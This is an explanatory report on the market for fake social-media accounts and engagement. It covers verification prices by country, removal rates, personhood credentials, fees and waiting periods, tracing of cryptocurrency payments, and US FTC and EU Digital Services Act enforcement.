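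The experiment tested a cheap, mass-market product on harmless posts. A government that runs its own accounts more carefully might lose fewer of them.

### Who else uses the same accounts

The accounts in the experiment also promoted material for other customers. Most of it was commercial, including cryptocurrency scams, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found accounts following Indian politicians and pages critical of Argentina's president, Javier Milei. On X, some accounts reposted criticism of the Democratic Party, and on Bluesky, some followed accounts critical of Donald Trump. Praise for China's military, new in 2025, appeared on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok, but the researchers could not tell who had paid for it.

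Sharing accounts between customers probably helps explain the low prices, since no single buyer has to cover the whole cost of an account. It also makes an account's support for a cause poor evidence of who controls it, because the same account may promote a politician and later a cryptocurrency.

Content adds little to the cost of fake accounts. The researchers estimated that €10 would pay for hundreds of AI-generated videos or thousands of images. They used software to publish their own AI-generated posts automatically. The platforms did not consistently resist engagement on AI-generated posts more than on those made by people.

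An Operator can also pay a platform directly to show its content. In the advertising test, campaigns from bought fake accounts received 206,234 views for €130, or 63 cents per thousand. Fake views on X cost about 6 cents per thousand, but they don't require anyone to watch, while a platform tries to show advertisements to real people. The advertisements received 200 likes, about one per thousand views, so they would have had little chance of spreading further without more money.

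The researchers then ordered fake comments on the advertisements. More than three times the number ordered appeared on Instagram, while fewer than 1% appeared on Facebook and none on TikTok. TikTok had removed the smallest share of accounts in the main experiment, so a platform that handles one form of manipulation poorly can still handle another well.

### Why an account costs more in Japan

Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code from a text message, and an underground market sells access to phone numbers that can receive one. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

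The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Japan and Australia have both, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

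The global average price also varied by platform, from about $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok to $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Sellers can use a single SIM card on hundreds of platforms, so they can recover its cost on the popular ones and charge very little for the rest.

A verified account costs more than the listed price because many verification attempts fail. The researchers successfully verified US Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If both charged 10 cents per attempt, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the first and 11 cents from the second. Much of the difference arose because platforms could recognise and reject phone numbers issued in bulk for business use.

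Strict rules in one country give its residents only partial protection. Facebook users usually cannot see where an account was registered, so an Operator can try to influence Japanese voters on Facebook without a Japanese number. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, which makes a local number more valuable. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices in the country voting rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations probably caused the rise, although prices alone do not identify the buyers.

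Governments have also acted against the suppliers. By September 2025, a Russian law against registering accounts for other people had led sellers to suspend verifications with Russian numbers, but sellers in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries. In April 2025, the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, which use large banks of SIM cards to mass-produce accounts. The law had not taken effect when the University of Cambridge described it that December. The index could show whether the British price rises from 10 cents, and whether prices elsewhere rise with it.

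Even Japanese verification prices would not deter every operator. By Michael Smith's own count, each of his streaming accounts earned about $3.18 a day. Leaving aside his other costs, that would repay a $4.93 verification in less than two days. Higher prices are more likely to deter people who get little from each account, such as those who buy followers out of vanity.

Identity checks also burden honest people. A rule that ties every SIM card to an identity document can exclude people without valid papers and expose whistleblowers and dissidents to anyone who obtains the records. Expensive SIM cards are hard on anyone with little money.

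VKontakte's fake accounts were by far the most expensive in the StratCom experiment. The researchers left the platform out of their advertising test because advertisers there have to pass complex, government-curated identity checks. They thought VKontakte's success against fake accounts might fit a wider tightening of digital control, but they could not establish the cause.

### Proof of personhood

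Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has not already used the same proof to open another. It might come from an official document, a meeting in person, or a scan of the face or eye. A phone number does not rule out that its user has other accounts.

A personhood credential is a digital token designed to prove that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing which one. In one common design, the credential always produces the same code on the same website but a different code on every other. This lets a website spot a second account made with the same credential, but prevents websites from comparing codes to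 track a person.

Under such a system, an Operator needs real people to lend their credentials. If they charge €20 each, the €1,000 in the earlier example pays for 50 accounts instead of 2,000. Bans also become more effective, because the lender cannot simply get another credential. But the price depends on what people will accept, which could be very little in a poor country.

Whoever issues the credentials has considerable power. A government could refuse them to its opponents, or issue thousands to people who do not exist. Accepting several issuers reduces the risk that one of them shuts people out, but someone might collect a credential from each. An Operator would also look for the least careful issuer, just as one now looks for the cheapest phone numbers. People who lack documents or do not want a company to scan their eyes could lose access.

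A platform could reduce the exclusion by letting anyone read and post, and requiring a credential only for likes to affect the recommender. People without a credential still couldn't influence what the system learned through their likes.

### Fees and waiting periods

A fee is simpler than an identity check. In the earlier example, a €1 joining fee would raise the cost of an account from €0.50 to €1.50 and cut the campaign's reach from 5,000 people to about 1,670. Honest users would have to pay it too. An office worker in Paris might not notice €1, but it could keep many people in poorer countries away. Paying by card also usually reveals the payer's name. A deposit returned after a year would cost honest users less, but they would still need the money and a way to pay.

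Waiting periods make removals more effective. Suppose a platform ignores an account's likes for its first five weeks. If it removes half of the fake accounts during that time, an Operator has to buy two for each one whose likes ever count. If it removes only 4%, as TikTok did in the StratCom experiment, the wait adds almost nothing to the cost. The effect could be smaller than these removal rates suggest, because an account that stays inactive during the wait gives a detector little evidence.

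An honest newcomer must wait five weeks to have any influence. An operator who plans ahead can open accounts early, so waiting periods most hinder campaigns that respond to sudden news.

### What takedowns add to the price

A consumer protection complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*, contains a rare record of how long one set of fake accounts lasted. According to the complaint, the company sold supplements under the name TruHeight and claimed they made children taller. In May 2023, it allegedly hired a contractor to run automated Facebook and Instagram profiles, which posted AI-generated comments on the company's pages.

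That October, one of the owners complained that the platforms had suspended almost 50 of the bots in a week. The contractor replied that 85 of the 156 bought profiles were still working, along with 12 of the roughly 20 it had made itself. About 55% had survived for roughly five months. The contractor said this was about what it had expected, which suggests it had allowed for the losses from the start.

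An Operator who expects to lose half the accounts can buy twice as many. In general,

cost per surviving account = price of an account ÷ (1 − share removed)

Raising the removal rate from 13% to 50%, roughly the change that the StratCom experiment recorded between 2024 and 2025, increases this cost by about 75%. Raising it from 50% to 96%, VKontakte's rate, multiplies the cost by more than twelve. When a platform already removes most fake accounts, catching a few more therefore adds a great deal to the Operator's costs.

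They are also likely to be the hardest to tell from real people, so a platform that pursues them may ban honest users more often. If it then asks those users for a document to get their accounts back, it has introduced an identity check for anyone who looks suspicious.

The speed of removal matters as well as the final rate. The StratCom providers delivered most of their orders within three days, so an account that disappeared in the fifth week had probably already delivered its likes. Removing it then hurts the provider more than the customer, because the provider must replace it before serving the next customer.

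### Following the payments

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the ten cryptocurrency payments in the StratCom experiment but could reliably follow only four. The others passed through services that pool customers' money, which hides where each payment goes next unless the service hands over its records.

The four traceable payments led to addresses that had received about $433,000 in total since 2023. One address received $265,261 of this in 681 payments over 26 months. These payments averaged about $390, compared with roughly $23 for the researchers' own, so the provider probably had much larger customers. It was very busy in 2024, when many countries held elections, but its business fell sharply afterwards. These sums are incomplete because a provider can create as many addresses as it likes.

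Cutting off payments could affect all of a provider's customers at once. The provider with the highest income was probably based in Russia, and EU sanctions prohibit companies under EU jurisdiction from providing cryptocurrency services to Russian residents. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues think the exchange that held this provider's wallet might have breached the sanctions, depending on who owned the wallet and which of the exchange's companies ran it. They recommend sanctioning providers and working more closely with financial investigators, but the experiment did not test whether either would raise prices.

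Providers could respond by moving to another payment service. Investigators who tried to follow them would need records that also cover that service's other customers, most of whom may have nothing to do with fake engagement.

### US law on fake reviews and followers

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews. It also bans anyone from buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, views, likes, shares and comments from bots or from accounts that don't belong to a real person. The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025).

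The ban on fake indicators applies only to buyers and sellers who knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake. It covers buyers only if they also used the indicators to misrepresent their own influence for a commercial purpose, so it doesn't seem to cover a politician who buys followers to win votes. It might still cover the seller, because it applies to the sale of any fake indicators that *can* be used for commercial deception.

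Platforms have few duties under the rule. According to FTC staff guidance, a business that only hosts customers' reviews is not liable for fake ones and does not have to investigate them. Private citizens also cannot sue under the rule, including a musician who loses listeners to a rival with fake streams.

The FTC began enforcing the rule slowly. Its first public action was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025 (Patterson, Remick and Kay, 2026, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*). The TruHeight case followed in April 2026. Besides the bots, the FTC accused the company of publishing reviews by its own employees and rewarding customers for five-star ratings.

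The company and its two owners settled. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but once they have paid $750,000, the FTC will suspend the rest because they cannot afford the full amount. The FTC brought charges under the new rule only over the reviews. It relied on its older general power against deception for the bots, probably because the bot activity it described dated from 2023, before the rule took effect.

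On 11 May 2026, the US Department of Justice and the Illinois Attorney General filed a complaint against the company Premium Home Service and its owner, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. They are seeking civil penalties, and Minnesota's Attorney General filed a similar lawsuit at the same time, according to LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026).

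In 2019, before the rule existed, the FTC settled with the owner of a company that had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers and over 32,000 for YouTube views. The FTC obtained a judgment of $2.5 million, the amount the owner had allegedly received from the business, but agreed to suspend the rest once the owner paid $250,000, which was less than $3 per order.

The maximum penalty is now much larger than the price of fake engagement. If a court treated a $10 order as one violation and imposed the full $53,088, the expected penalty would exceed the price even if only one order in 5,000 led to a case. Whether this deters anyone depends on how often the authorities catch buyers and sellers, and whether those caught can pay.

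### The EU's duties for large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts more responsibility on platforms. Its strictest rules for platforms apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. These services must assess the risks their systems create for society, including risks to elections. The assessment must cover deliberate manipulation through fake accounts or automation, and the platform must take reasonable, proportionate steps to reduce the risks it finds. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for violations.

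The Act does not set a maximum number of fake accounts or a minimum removal rate. A platform can therefore miss many fake accounts without automatically breaking the law, and the Commission has to show that the platform's precautions were inadequate. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues observed that commercial manipulation was still widely available despite the Act, although removal rates had risen since their previous test. Their experiment could not show whether the Act caused the rise.

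The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania annulled its presidential election, partly to examine whether TikTok had done enough to stop coordinated accounts from manipulating its recommender. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the transparency rules of the Digital Services Act. One of the breaches was that X's blue tick suggested an account was verified, although anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check.
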